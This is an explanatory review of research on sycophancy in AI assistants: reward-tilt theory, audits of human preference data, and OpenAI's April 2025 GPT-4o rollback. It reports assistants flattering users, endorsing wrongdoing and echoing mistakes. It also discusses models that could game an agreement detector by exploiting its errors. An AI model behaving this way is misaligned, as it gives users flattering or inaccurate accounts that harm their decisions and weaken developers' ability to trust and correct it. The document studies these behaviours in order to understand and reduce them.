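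Real choices may not fit any single set of scores. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four answers where the average log-odds favour agreement by 0.32 but the best-fitting scores favour correction by 0.07. They also prove a limit on how far the tilt can fall below the average log-odds. Let ε be the reward model's average error in predicting the probabilities for mixed pairs, and suppose that the true and predicted probabilities all stay between δ and 1 − δ. The tilt is then at least the average log-odds minus ε / (δ(1 − δ)). If all the probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, an average error of one percentage point could put the tilt at most 0.11 below the average log-odds. If the average log-odds favoured agreement by 0.20, the scores would still favour agreement after that error, but an error of two points could eliminate the tilt.

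Collecting more labels would not remove the bias. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that averaging reduces errors that vary randomly around a stable preference, but not a persistent shift in one direction. They discuss raters working under strain, and offer a hypothesis rather than data, but the statistical point also applies to a shared preference for gentleness. A few raters are enough to cause such a shift. If one rater in ten always chose the soft answer and the other nine each chose it half the time, it would win 55% of the time.

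### What optimization does with the scores

Shapira and colleagues write the aim of the optimization stage as the average reward minus the penalty for drifting from the starting model. The penalty is 1/β times a measure of distance called the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The number β is the optimization strength, and a larger β means a weaker penalty. The exact solution is simple:

new probability of an answer = old probability × exp(β × reward) / Z

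Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Training makes high-scoring answers more common and low-scoring ones rarer, and a larger β increases the difference.

The paper's central theorem follows from this formula. For any measurable feature of an answer, such as whether it agrees with the user, optimization changes the feature's average by the feature's covariance with exp(β × reward), calculated over the old model's answers and divided by Z. Covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together, so optimization makes the assistant more sycophantic exactly when agreeing answers have a higher average exp(β × reward) than other answers. If optimization is light, this happens when agreeing answers have the higher average reward.

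The theorem also allows for degrees of agreement. This matters for softened criticism because an answer that mentions, near its end, the $2 loss on each lunch is somewhere between praise and correction.

To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose raters choose the soft answer in 55% of mixed pairs, which gives log-odds of about 0.20. Suppose also that all soft answers get the same score and all corrections get a score 0.20 lower. Before optimization, the assistant gives the soft answer 30% of the time, so the odds of a soft answer start at 3 to 7. Each unit of optimization strength multiplies those odds by 55/45. The last column shows the result if raters instead chose the correction 55% of the time.

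| Optimization strength (β) | Soft answers if 55% of choices favour softness | Soft answers if 55% of choices favour correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 34% | 26% |
| 5 | 54% | 14% |
| 10 | 76% | 5% |

A slight preference among raters can thus become the assistant's usual behaviour. An equally slight preference against soft answers would nearly eliminate them through the same mechanism. These figures aren't estimates for any real assistant, because real answers within each group have different scores and the effect of a given strength depends on the scale of the rewards.

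Demonstrators influence the outcome through the starting share of soft answers. If soft demonstrations raised that share from 30% to 50% and raters had no preference, it would stay at 50% however strong the optimization was. At an optimization strength of 5, a 55% preference for softness would raise it to 73%, and a 55% preference for correction would lower it to 27%. If the mum effect mainly affects what people write, as the experiments suggest, raters who favour correction could undo much of its influence.

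The starting share of agreeing answers also limits the change. Shapira and colleagues show that the shift is proportional to this share multiplied by the share of correcting answers. They conclude that a model that is confident of the facts whatever the user's opinion should show almost no amplification. In the example, a starting share of 1% would rise only to about 7% at a strength of 10.

### When a majority of soft choices is not enough

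Raters can choose the soft answer in most mixed pairs and still produce a reward that favours correction on average, because the reward is based on log-odds, which grow very large when raters are nearly unanimous. Shapira and colleagues prove that a few strong preferences for correction can outweigh many mild ones for agreement, however large the majority for agreement.

In the lunch plan example, suppose nine in ten soft answers praise the plan and mention the delivery costs late, and raters choose these over a correction 60% of the time. The other one in ten tell the owner to sign a lease today, and raters choose these over a correction only 1% of the time. Raters then choose soft answers in about 54% of all comparisons with corrections, but the average log-odds of choosing a soft answer are −0.09. Corrections therefore have the higher average score, so very light optimization would make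 the assistant slightly less soft.

That protection wouldn't last in this example. Optimization soon removes the reckless answers, and the mildly soft ones, which score above corrections, take their place. At an optimization strength of 1, the soft share would rise from 30% to about 37%. Raters' strong dislike of blatant flattery might do little to prevent the subtler kind.

A few very good corrections can also cause stronger optimization to reduce the share of soft answers, even when light optimization increases it. Suppose every soft answer scores 1, nine in ten corrections score 0, and one in ten scores 3. Soft answers have the higher average, so light optimization favours them. At a strength of 1, however, the high-scoring corrections count for so much that the soft share falls slightly below its starting point. Developers can therefore misjudge what heavier training will do if they look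 only at average scores and not at the highest-scoring answers of each kind.

### Tilt in real reward models

Shapira and colleagues then measured tilt in three public reward models trained on human comparisons, ranging from roughly 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters. They used factual questions from Sharma and colleagues' test collection. In some prompts the user suggests an answer, for example that muscle can turn into fat without exercise. In others the user challenges the assistant's first answer by asking, "Are you sure?"

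For each prompt, they generated 64 answers with an instruction to support the user's position and 64 with an instruction to correct it, then compared the average scores of the two groups. The answers generated to support the user's position had the higher average on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. This share was similar across the three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

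The reward models favoured correction on most prompts, which is evidence against a general human preference for agreement, at least on questions of fact. But on a large minority, 30 to 40%, the reward would push the assistant towards repeating a user's mistake. This percentage doesn't measure how strongly the reward models favoured one response over the other, so it can't show whether training on all the prompts together would increase sycophancy.

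Style may explain part of the result. The two instructions could have produced answers that differed in warmth, length or confidence as well as in agreement, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or the strength of sentiment. Their prompts also include a template in which the user suggests the right answer, and in one of their examples the user guesses that the assistant's favorite color is blue. So some of the positive tilts may not reward an error.

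The test is also weak evidence about softened criticism. The agreeing answers were written under instructions not to admit that the user might be wrong, so they were plain endorsements, with no corrections softened by praise. Someone who is wrong about muscle and fat also has much less to lose than someone whose business plan has failed, so trivia questions are a poor way to detect whether reluctance to hurt people affects ratings.

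Shapira and colleagues next tested whether the sign of the tilt predicts whether optimization increases or reduces sycophancy. They used best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers to a prompt and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. As N grew, the share of sycophantic answers rose on prompts where the tilt favoured agreement and fell on prompts where it favoured correction. They had measured the tilt on a different model's answers, so the prediction carried over from one model's answers to another's.

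Best-of-N can increase the share of soft answers more than the gradual optimization in the worked example, because it uses only the order of the scores. If all soft answers scored even slightly above all corrections, the procedure would choose a soft one whenever at least one of the N was soft. If 30% of answers were soft at the start, that would happen 76% of the time for N = 4 and 97% of the time for N = 10, whether raters had preferred soft answers 55% or 95% of the time. In practice the scores of the two groups overlap, which weakens the effect.

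Shapira and colleagues also compared a public model before and after reinforcement learning and found the later version more sycophantic. This is weaker evidence for their explanation, because they did not run that training themselves, and it may have used a different reward from the ones they measured.

### A penalty for agreement

If the reward has a tilt, a developer can subtract it. Shapira and colleagues look for the smallest change to training that keeps the assistant from agreeing with mistaken users more often than it did before optimization. The answer is to deduct a fixed amount λ from the reward of every agreeing answer when the user is wrong:

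λ = max(0, (1/β) · ln(m₁ / m₀))

Here m₁ is the average of exp(β × reward) over agreeing answers, and m₀ is the same average over correcting ones. If m₁ is no larger than m₀, optimization would not increase agreement, so the penalty is zero. In the worked example, λ equals the difference in scores, 0.20, at every strength, and the soft share stays at 30%.

The penalty lowers the reward for all agreeing answers to a prompt by the same amount, so the ranking among agreeing answers doesn't change, and neither does the ranking among corrections. Shapira and colleagues prove that the model trained with this penalty stays closer to the model ordinary training would have produced than any other trained model that meets the condition. Finding a separate penalty for each prompt would take a lot of computation, and the penalties might not carry over to new prompts, so they also derive a single penalty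 that holds agreement steady on average.

The penalty only prevents the assistant from becoming softer, so if demonstrations had already made it too soft, it would stay that way. Shapira and colleagues did not test the penalty in training, but they cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a signal of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection.

The proofs also assume a reward model with unlimited data and capacity, and an optimizer that reaches the exact solution. In practice, reward models learn from a limited number of comparisons, and training can produce answers that exploit a reward model's mistakes. Either of these could change the predicted effect.

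When criticism is softened, the hardest requirement to meet is probably a reliable detector of agreement. The developer has to know that the user is wrong and whether the answer agrees with him. Shapira and colleagues warn that neutrality is hard to tell from soft endorsement, and that an assistant trained against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit its errors. An assistant responding to the lunch plan could avoid the penalty by dropping its open praise while still leaving the $2 loss until the end.

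## What audits of preference data show

Researchers can test the third link in the explanation on existing data. They have a language model label both answers in each of a set of past comparisons, then count how often the more agreeable answer won. This shows whether raters favoured answers that go along with the user, whatever the raters' reasons.

### Early findings from Anthropic's data

In an influential early audit, Sharma and colleagues (2023) analyzed 15,000 pairs of replies from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers chose between two replies to messages they had written. The researchers used GPT-4 to compare the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy, and how well they matched the user's beliefs, biases and preferences. They then used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature changed a reply's chance of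 being chosen when the other features were equal.

Using only these features, the statistical model predicted the workers' choices in 71.3% of new pairs, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's views was consistently one of the most predictive features. But no feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, so a reply that matched the user's views would beat an otherwise equal one at most about 56% of the time. Workers also favoured truthful replies, so the two preferences conflicted when a user was wrong.

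Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions and asks for a comment. They compared three replies: a persuasive one that agreed with the user, one that only said the user was wrong, and one that also explained why. The reward model used to train Claude 2, which was trained partly on the HH-RLHF comparisons, scored the agreeing reply above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the agreeing reply, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply scored higher 45% of the time.

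The 95% figure is weak evidence of a preference for agreement, because the bare corrections gave no details and the agreeing replies were unusually polished. Sharma and colleagues generated 4,096 agreeing replies to each prompt and kept the one that another reward model scored highest. The 45% figure is more informative, though it also comes from a comparison with a reply selected for its high score.

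Crowdworkers without internet access, five for each pair, also compared the agreeing replies with the explained corrections. They had not written the prompts and did not hold the misconceptions, so they were outside raters like those described in the first section. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions, defined as those to which Claude 2 gave a higher probability of being true. Ignorance explains this pattern better than kindness does, because raters who couldn't tell which reply was right would make more errors on subtle mistakes, whereas raters who wanted to spare the user's feelings could do so on obvious mistakes too.

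### Replies that save the user's face

Few people who ask for advice state a misconception that an auditor can fact-check. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) therefore measured a broader behavior that they call social sycophancy. They draw on the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of "face", the image of themselves that people want to maintain in front of others. A reply can protect a user's face by affirming them or by not challenging them.

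One audit measured validation, indirectness and acceptance of the user's framing in preference data. A reply is validating if it reassures the user about their feelings or point of view. It is indirect if it hedges or makes vague suggestions where it could give clear guidance. It accepts the framing if it adopts the user's assumptions without questioning them. GPT-4o judged whether each reply showed each behaviour, and on each measure it agreed with the majority of three expert annotators at least 83% of the time.

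Cheng and colleagues compared preferred and rejected replies to 1,445 requests for advice from the LMSys, UltraFeedback and PRISM datasets. They made the same comparison in a random sample of 10,000 pairs from HH-RLHF.

| Behaviour | Advice requests: preferred replies | Advice requests: rejected replies | HH-RLHF: preferred replies | HH-RLHF: rejected replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | 38% | 33% | 5% | 4% |
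| Indirectness | 58% | 54% | 47% | 41% |
| Accepting the framing | 18% | 19% | 55% | 55% |

The differences in validation and indirectness were statistically significant but small. In HH-RLHF, validation was rare in both preferred and rejected replies, appearing in only about one more preferred reply per hundred. The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they accepted the user's framing, so the judgments favoured neither replies that left a doubtful assumption alone nor replies that questioned it.

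Indirectness is the measure closest to softened criticism. An assistant is being indirect if it tells the owner of the lunch business to "consider reviewing delivery costs" when he loses $2 on every sale. The six-point difference in HH-RLHF fits the idea that people prefer such replies. But a reply can also hedge because the answer is uncertain, and validation can be the right response to someone who is upset. Cheng and colleagues note that whether these behaviours are appropriate depends heavily on context, and their comparison of preferred and rejected replies doesn't distinguish when they are appropriate.

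### Separating deserved from undeserved agreement

Bhattacharjee and colleagues made that separation in October 2026. Their grader, a language model, first records whether a claim holds up. It labels the claim valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, based on religion or values, or unverifiable, as when a user says that his boss yelled at him. It also records how open the user seems to disagreement and how much harm a wrong reply could do. It then places the reply's treatment of the claim on the seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation.

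Researchers tested the grader on 299 replies that three of them had labelled by hand. It matched the majority label on 92%. In all 24 disagreements, the grader flagged inappropriate agreement and the majority did not, so it probably overestimates how common sycophancy is. On another 99 examples, it matched 93% of the labels that five experts had decided together.

The audit covers three collections, which came about in different ways:

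- **HH-RLHF.** Paid crowdworkers picked the more helpful of two replies. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe them as playing the role of a user.
- **Chatbot Arena.** Members of the public typed their own requests on an open website and voted for one of two replies, usually from different models. They were real users, and perhaps chose whatever they personally liked.
- **Community Alignment.** Annotators in five countries chose among four replies, for a project designed to study how people's values differ. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that this purpose may have led annotators to judge with values in mind.

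They sampled up to 50,000 examples from each collection and graded the 41,783 in which the user made at least one claim: 18,060 from HH-RLHF, 12,759 from Chatbot Arena and 10,964 from Community Alignment. They split each four-way choice in Community Alignment into pairs. The gap in the table below is the share of pairs in which the preferred reply was more agreeable minus the share in which it was less agreeable. The last column leaves out ties.

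| Collection | Preferred reply more agreeable | Equal | Preferred reply less agreeable | Gap | How often the more agreeable reply won, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5% | 52% |

A tie was the most common result in all three collections. When the replies differed, raters in the first two chose the more agreeable one about 60% of the time, while those in Community Alignment were split almost evenly.

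Three of the audit's authors also helped create Community Alignment, the collection with the smallest gap. However, the gap was also smallest there when two other language models did the grading, at +1.5% to +3.4%, compared with +7% to +10% in the other two collections. The graders agreed less on individual cases, with any two giving the same verdict on which of two replies was more agreeable, or whether they tied, in only 54 to 61% of pairs. The overall direction is therefore more certain than the exact size of any gap.

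### Where raters favour agreement

If raters simply liked flattery, they should favour agreement even when the user is wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that it depended on the collection and on the kind of claim:

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1% | +11.5% | +3.1% |
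| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |
| Unverifiable, about the user's own actions or work | +8.6% | +7.9% | −1.5% |

A preference for agreement in the first two rows is harmless, since a reply should agree with a user who is right. In HH-RLHF, this preference was much weaker for invalid moral claims than for valid factual ones, as one would expect from careful raters. Chatbot Arena voters, by contrast, favoured the more agreeable reply most strongly, by 23.4 points, when the user had made an invalid claim about morals or about other people. Annotators in Community Alignment slightly favoured the less agreeable reply to such claims.

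Results from a single slice call for some caution because Bhattacharjee and colleagues report every slice with more than 100 comparisons. In a slice with only slightly more than 100, chance alone could move the gap by more than ten points. The gap also varies more within Community Alignment than the average suggests. Among annotators in the United States, it was +10.1% for invalid factual claims (375 comparisons) and −14.2% for contested claims that users made about themselves (267 comparisons).

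Raters also generally favoured agreeable replies more strongly when users seemed closed to disagreement, either because they were defensive or because they treated the question as settled. For valid claims in Chatbot Arena, the gap in favour of agreeable replies was +21.8% when the user seemed closed and +13.4% when the user invited criticism. The figures were +19.3% and +13.9% in HH-RLHF, and +8.6% and +3.2% in Community Alignment. When Chatbot Arena users made invalid claims but seemed open to criticism, voters slightly favoured the less agreeable reply, by 3.5 points. DePaulo and Bell's students similarly criticized more openly when urged to be honest, although they were giving criticism and these voters were receiving it.

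The pattern has exceptions. For unverifiable claims in HH-RLHF, raters favoured agreement a little less with closed users (+5.6%) than with open ones (+8.4%).

The effect of the stakes was inconsistent. As the possible harm from wrongly agreeing rose from low to high, the gap grew from 7.8% to 16.3% in Chatbot Arena, fell from 12.5% to 2.9% in HH-RLHF and stayed near zero in Community Alignment. Abi-Esber and colleagues had found that critics underestimate people's wish for feedback most when the problem is important. If raters made the same mistake, they should favour agreement more at high stakes in all three collections, but they clearly did so only in Chatbot Arena.

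### How much a small preference could matter

The worry about training concerns mixed pairs in which the user is wrong, whereas the gaps so far compare degrees of agreement. The audit's closest figures come from pairs in which the grader found inappropriate agreement in only one of the two replies. These pairs made up about 20% of the graded comparisons in Chatbot Arena, 15% in HH-RLHF and 13% in Community Alignment. Raters chose the reply with the inappropriate agreement 55% of the time in Chatbot Arena, 58% in HH-RLHF and 50% in Community Alignment.

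These percentages are strong evidence against the broad claim that people reliably reward flattery. Even in HH-RLHF, raters chose the other reply in more than 40% of these pairs. Some of the preference for agreement was also justified. In Chatbot Arena, when only one reply wrongly challenged the user, voters rejected that reply 74% of the time, more consistently than they favored unjustified praise.

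A small preference could still affect a trained model. In the previous section's worked example, raters chose soft answers 55% of the time, and optimization made such answers the assistant's usual behaviour. The percentages for Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF are at least that high. But they are averages over many different prompts, and how far the reward tilts depends on the strength of the preference in each pair, so they don't establish that either dataset would tilt the reward towards sycophancy.

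Errors by the grader could distort the percentages in either direction. Random errors would pull them towards 50% and hide part of a real preference. The grader also tends to label too many responses as sycophantic, which could exaggerate the preference if those responses include gentle but adequate corrections that raters had good reason to choose.

Even deserved agreement could cause trouble in training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that raters may rightly reward replies that validate many valid claims, and a model could still learn from this that agreement in general is rewarded. Shapira and colleagues describe a similar risk with opinions. If raters on both sides of an issue favour whichever reply shares the user's view, a reward model can learn that agreement is good, even though the data contain both views. On this account, a reward model might score praise for the lunch plan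 highly because raters had rightly preferred praise for many sound plans.

Training results are also mixed. When Sharma and colleagues used the Claude 2 reward model to pick the best of up to 32 replies, two kinds of sycophancy became less common: changing an answer to suit the user's stated belief, and repeating the user's mistake about who wrote a poem. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, however, the assistant became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to adjust its feedback on a text to whether the user liked it. Adjusting feedback in this way is the closest of these behaviors to softening criticism. The reward model was also trained on AI judgments about harmlessness, so human raters may not be responsible for all of its effects.

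Bhattacharjee and colleagues audited human comparisons but did not train a model on them. The model they trained used rewards from AI judges, so its results are evidence about a different source of sycophancy.

### Motives and wording

The clearest signs of a preference for agreement come from Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF, the collections with the larger gaps. The mum effect, in the strict sense of reluctance to give someone else bad news, can't explain them, because people were judging replies to their own messages and so were receiving any criticism rather than delivering it. A voter who seems closed to disagreement and then picks the reply that agrees with him is probably choosing what he wanted to hear, though an audit can't show why he chose it.

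The best evidence on outside raters comes from Sharma and colleagues' experiment with misconceptions, in which raters tended to prefer corrections. This contrast fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that self-agreement has more effect when people rate responses to their own prompts. The evidence so far can't confirm the conjecture, because the studies also differ in their prompts, models and instructions. A weaker bias among outside raters also wouldn't distinguish self-agreement from pride, since neither applies to someone who didn't write the prompt.

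It is also hard to separate wording from substance in these audits. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' scale gives a strong challenge 0 points, a soft challenge 1 and explicit validation 6. A rater who picks flattery over a correction adds to the gap in agreeability, but so does one who picks a tactful correction over a blunt one, even though both corrections tell the user what he needs to know. This may be one reason the gap in HH-RLHF is 10.6 points for agreeability but only 2.3 for inappropriate agreement. Pairs in which the user was right also contribute to the larger figure.

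To isolate the effect of wording, a researcher could write the same criticism twice, once bluntly and once gently, and ask raters which they prefer. No known study does this. Zhao and Hawkins's experiment comes closest, but the replies in each pair expressed different ratings of the work, so they differed in message as well as tone.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), a study of biases in reward models, includes one prompt that has a language model rewrite an answer to validate the user's perspective and mirror his language, and another that has it remove such language. Comparing the two versions would come closer to testing tone alone, though validating a user's perspective can also change what an answer tells him.

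### Evidence on demonstrations

The psychology experiments suggested that people should soften criticism more in what they write than in what they choose, so demonstrations matter at least as much as ratings. No known study has checked whether human demonstrators soften criticism when they write model answers, and the available evidence is indirect.

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers had released versions from each stage of training. They checked each version for three kinds of sycophancy: giving up correct answers under pressure, echoing users' opinions, and helping users save face, which they measured with a test from ELEPHANT.

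After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, the models already scored at least 92% as high as they did after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. On the face-saving test, the models scored 41% to 53% before fine-tuning, 75% to 84% after it, and 74% to 88% after preference training.

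Yang and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in the training data. They recorded each model's internal activity while the model gave answers that agreed or disagreed with a user's opinion, and used the average difference as a direction for sycophancy. Pushing activity along this direction made SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 much more sycophantic in open-ended replies but hardly changed OLMo 3. The researchers then measured how strongly each training example activated the direction.

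On average, the example answers activated it about as strongly as the preference data did, but the models had seen 7 to 43 times as many example answers. In every model, the four collections that activated it most were sets of example answers. In the preference data, chosen replies activated it more than rejected ones in all three models, which agrees with the other audits.

This supports the idea that models can learn sycophancy by imitation. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) had already reported that instruction tuning, which also trains a model on example answers, made Google's PaLM models more likely to follow a user's opinion on questions with no correct answer.

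Yang and colleagues' study provides little evidence about human demonstrators, because language models wrote a sizable part of its example answers and had themselves undergone preference training. The softness could therefore have begun with raters at another company and reached the new models through the older models' text. The measure is also imprecise. Texts that scored high often contained words such as "glad" and "fun", so it may partly detect cheerfulness. Because it was derived from agreement with opinions, it could also miss a correction that an assistant had merely softened.

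People's ordinary writing gives some reason to doubt that human demonstrations would soften bad news very much. Cheng and colleagues compared 11 assistants with people who answered the same requests for advice. On average, the assistants validated the asker in 72% of replies, compared with 22% for the people. They were indirect in 84%, compared with 21%, and accepted the asker's framing in 88%, compared with 60%. An assistant that learned to imitate these people would be far blunter than the assistants tested.

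The comparison with demonstrators is loose, however. A person who answers a stranger's question speaks for himself, while a demonstrator writes as a company's assistant and follows instructions on how it should sound. If those instructions ask for warmth, he may write more softly than he would elsewhere, even if he isn't reluctant to criticize.

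## Other sources of the same behaviour: users' ratings, base models and AI judges

Assistants go along with people far more often than human advisers do, so they can't have learned all of this behaviour by copying human reticence. Users may reward praise when they rate answers to their own questions. The base model may already tend to agree with people, and training it to be friendly may strengthen that tendency. Where AI judges have replaced human raters, their instructions may lead them to reward agreement too. Any of these could produce sycophancy even if no rater or demonstrator felt reluctant to give bad news.

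### How often assistants take the user's side

The largest comparison with human advice is *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science* and led by the same researcher as *ELEPHANT*. It tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini, Llama and DeepSeek. A language model classified whether each reply endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. The endorsement rate excludes replies that took no explicit side, so for the 3,027 advice requests it is based on a median of 885 replies per model.

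| Material | Assistants' average endorsement rate | Human rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3,027 requests for advice | about 87% | 39% |
| 2,000 Reddit posts by people whom the forum had judged to be in the wrong | 51% | 0% |
| 6,560 statements describing deception, illegality or other harmful acts | 47% | none given |

The paper's headline is that AI affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". This figure is almost certainly in percentage points. Cheng and colleagues chart the advice results as differences from the human rate, averaging 48, and it is impossible to calculate a relative increase over the 0% in the second row. The three results they report (48, 51 and 47) also average 49. The table's 87% is therefore calculated in percentage points, whereas a relative increase of 49% over the human rate of 39% would give about 58%. The average is slightly odd, since it combines two differences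 from human answers with one plain rate.

The technology news site The Decoder describes a case from the study in which someone asked whether it had been all right to leave rubbish hanging on a tree in a park with no bins. The most popular human answer on Reddit was that parks omit bins because visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o told the user, "Your intention to clean up after yourselves is commendable," and called the lack of bins unfortunate.

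Imitating these human advisers wouldn't produce such a gap, but optimization could if raters slightly preferred soft answers. In the simplified example from the section on formal models, a 55% preference for soft answers would raise a rate of 39% to 87% at an optimization strength of about 12. That preference could come from any of the sources in this section as easily as from the mum effect.

However, the human answers were not typical, because they came from professional columnists and top-voted Reddit replies, according to the preprint of the same study (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). Other people may have written gentler replies that got fewer votes. The 0% in the second row also results from selection, because the researchers chose only posts whose writers the forum had condemned.

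Most people who vote on a Reddit reply didn't ask the question, so they resemble outside raters, and they voted fairly blunt answers to the top. That fits the experiments in which critics were frank when the person concerned would never learn their opinion. The votes are weak evidence about paid raters, though, since people who enjoy judging strangers may be over-represented on such forums.

### Recipients who like to hear that they were right

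Cheng and colleagues then tested what kind of advice people prefer to receive, in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being the person whom Reddit users had judged to be wrong in a conflict, and read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with a model set to either endorse or disapprove of what they had done.

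The table shows how much higher people's ratings were after an endorsing reply than after a disapproving one, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | Quality of the reply | Trust in the adviser's ability | Willingness to return | Belief that one was in the right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, friendly or machine-like style (804 people) | +0.64 | +0.47 | +0.83 | +2.07 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI (801 people) | +0.90 | +0.68 | +0.96 | +1.55 |
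| Real conflict, live chat (800 people) | +0.46 | +0.43 | +0.61 | +1.03 |

People also became less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship, by 0.49 points in the live chat and by over a point in the imagined conflicts. When participants in the imagined conflicts wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an endorsing one. So the replies that people rated more highly also left them more confident in a judgment that other people had rejected.

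The mum effect can't explain these preferences, because they are the recipients' own, and they don't require vanity either. Participants often described the endorsing models as "objective", "fair" or "honest", which suggests that many believed the reply was right. This is the self-agreement that Shapira and colleagues proposed as a source of reward tilt. The preference was at least as large among people who only imagined being in the wrong as among people discussing their own lives. Raters who are told to judge an answer as if they were the user may therefore share it, though the two kinds of experiment differed in other ways.

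The first experiment also comes close to testing the effect of wording, which the audits did not do. Among both the replies that endorsed the user and those that did not, half had a warm, informal, human-like style and half had a neutral, machine-like one. People gave higher quality ratings to replies that endorsed the user, and style had no reliable effect on the ratings. This counts against the idea that recipients mainly reward a pleasant tone, although a friendly style is not quite the same as softened criticism, since a chatty reply can still tell the user plainly that he behaved badly.

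Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement with disapproval and included no neutral condition, partly because people often took neutral replies as agreement. The differences in the table might therefore reflect dislike of disapproval as much as enjoyment of praise. People also rated single replies instead of choosing between two, so the figures don't convert into the log-odds a reward model would learn.

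### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI encountered this preference in ChatGPT. On Friday, April 25, 2025, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users then talked to. By Sunday, its staff could see the model had become too eager to please. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours.

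OpenAI published two explanations. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It said the model had drifted towards replies that were "overly supportive but disingenuous", and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

The second explanation, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), is more specific. OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The developers added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to these signals, changed how the model used memories of earlier conversations and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding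 sycophancy in check".

Users' approval affected the release decision as well as the training. Before launch, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The model also did well on other automated tests, but none of the tests used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI followed the users' response and launched the model, which it later called the wrong decision. Users' approval is a poor test for sycophancy because users may like a model more when it is sycophantic.

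This is the clearest case of users' ratings contributing to sycophancy in a widely used assistant, but it isn't a controlled experiment. OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment and said only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. Nobody outside the company can tell how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings mattered compared with the other changes.

The remark about the main reward signal is also relevant to the mum effect, but OpenAI doesn't explain what that signal consisted of. If it came largely from paid raters or a model trained on their judgments, then outside raters were restraining sycophancy while users encouraged it, which would match the difference between outside raters and recipients in the earlier experiments. If it came mostly from written rules and AI judges, the episode provides little evidence about raters.

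### What the starting model contributes

Preference training starts from a model that already has habits, and these may persist after training. Murthy and colleagues tested this using the weights from the polite-speech formula. They trained all eight combinations of two starting models (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct), two feedback datasets and two training algorithms. One dataset, HH-RLHF, contains human judgments. The other, UltraFeedback, is synthetic and emphasizes following instructions, truthfulness and honesty.

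In each configuration, the researchers trained the model to imitate the preferred answers and then ran one round of preference training. At regular intervals they gave the model the same choice among eight phrases that Yoon and colleagues had given people, and estimated the three weights from its answers.

Qwen gave more weight to information and less to appearance than Llama did, whichever feedback and algorithm the researchers used. These weights changed most in the first quarter of training. The difference between the two models remained after that, even when they were trained on the same data. Murthy and colleagues conclude that the starting model and its earlier training may matter more than the choice of feedback or algorithm.

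The feedback still had an effect, in the direction the mum-effect explanation predicts. Both models put more weight on pleasing the listener, and less on informing him, after training on the human judgments than after training on the synthetic ones. However, the two datasets differ in purpose as well as in the source of their judgments. HH-RLHF puts more emphasis on harmlessness, which might encourage gentleness for reasons unrelated to any reluctance among the workers.

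The experiment is also limited evidence about the starting model. Both models' makers had already trained them to follow instructions, so the differences between them may partly come from earlier human or AI feedback. For one of the two algorithms, the researchers used an existing reward model trained on parts of both collections, which would reduce the contrast between the collections. A higher weight on pleasing also isn't necessarily sycophancy. Murthy and colleagues expected a sycophantic speaker to put a lot of weight on seeming kind and little on the listener's actual feelings or on informing him. They found that pattern in commercial models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI when the models were instructed to make someone feel good rather than give informative feedback.

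Developers normally build a reward model by further training an existing language model on comparisons, so its scores may reflect the original model as well as the raters. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined ten leading public reward models, some built on Google's Gemma and others on Meta's Llama. They gave each one prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded its score for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary.

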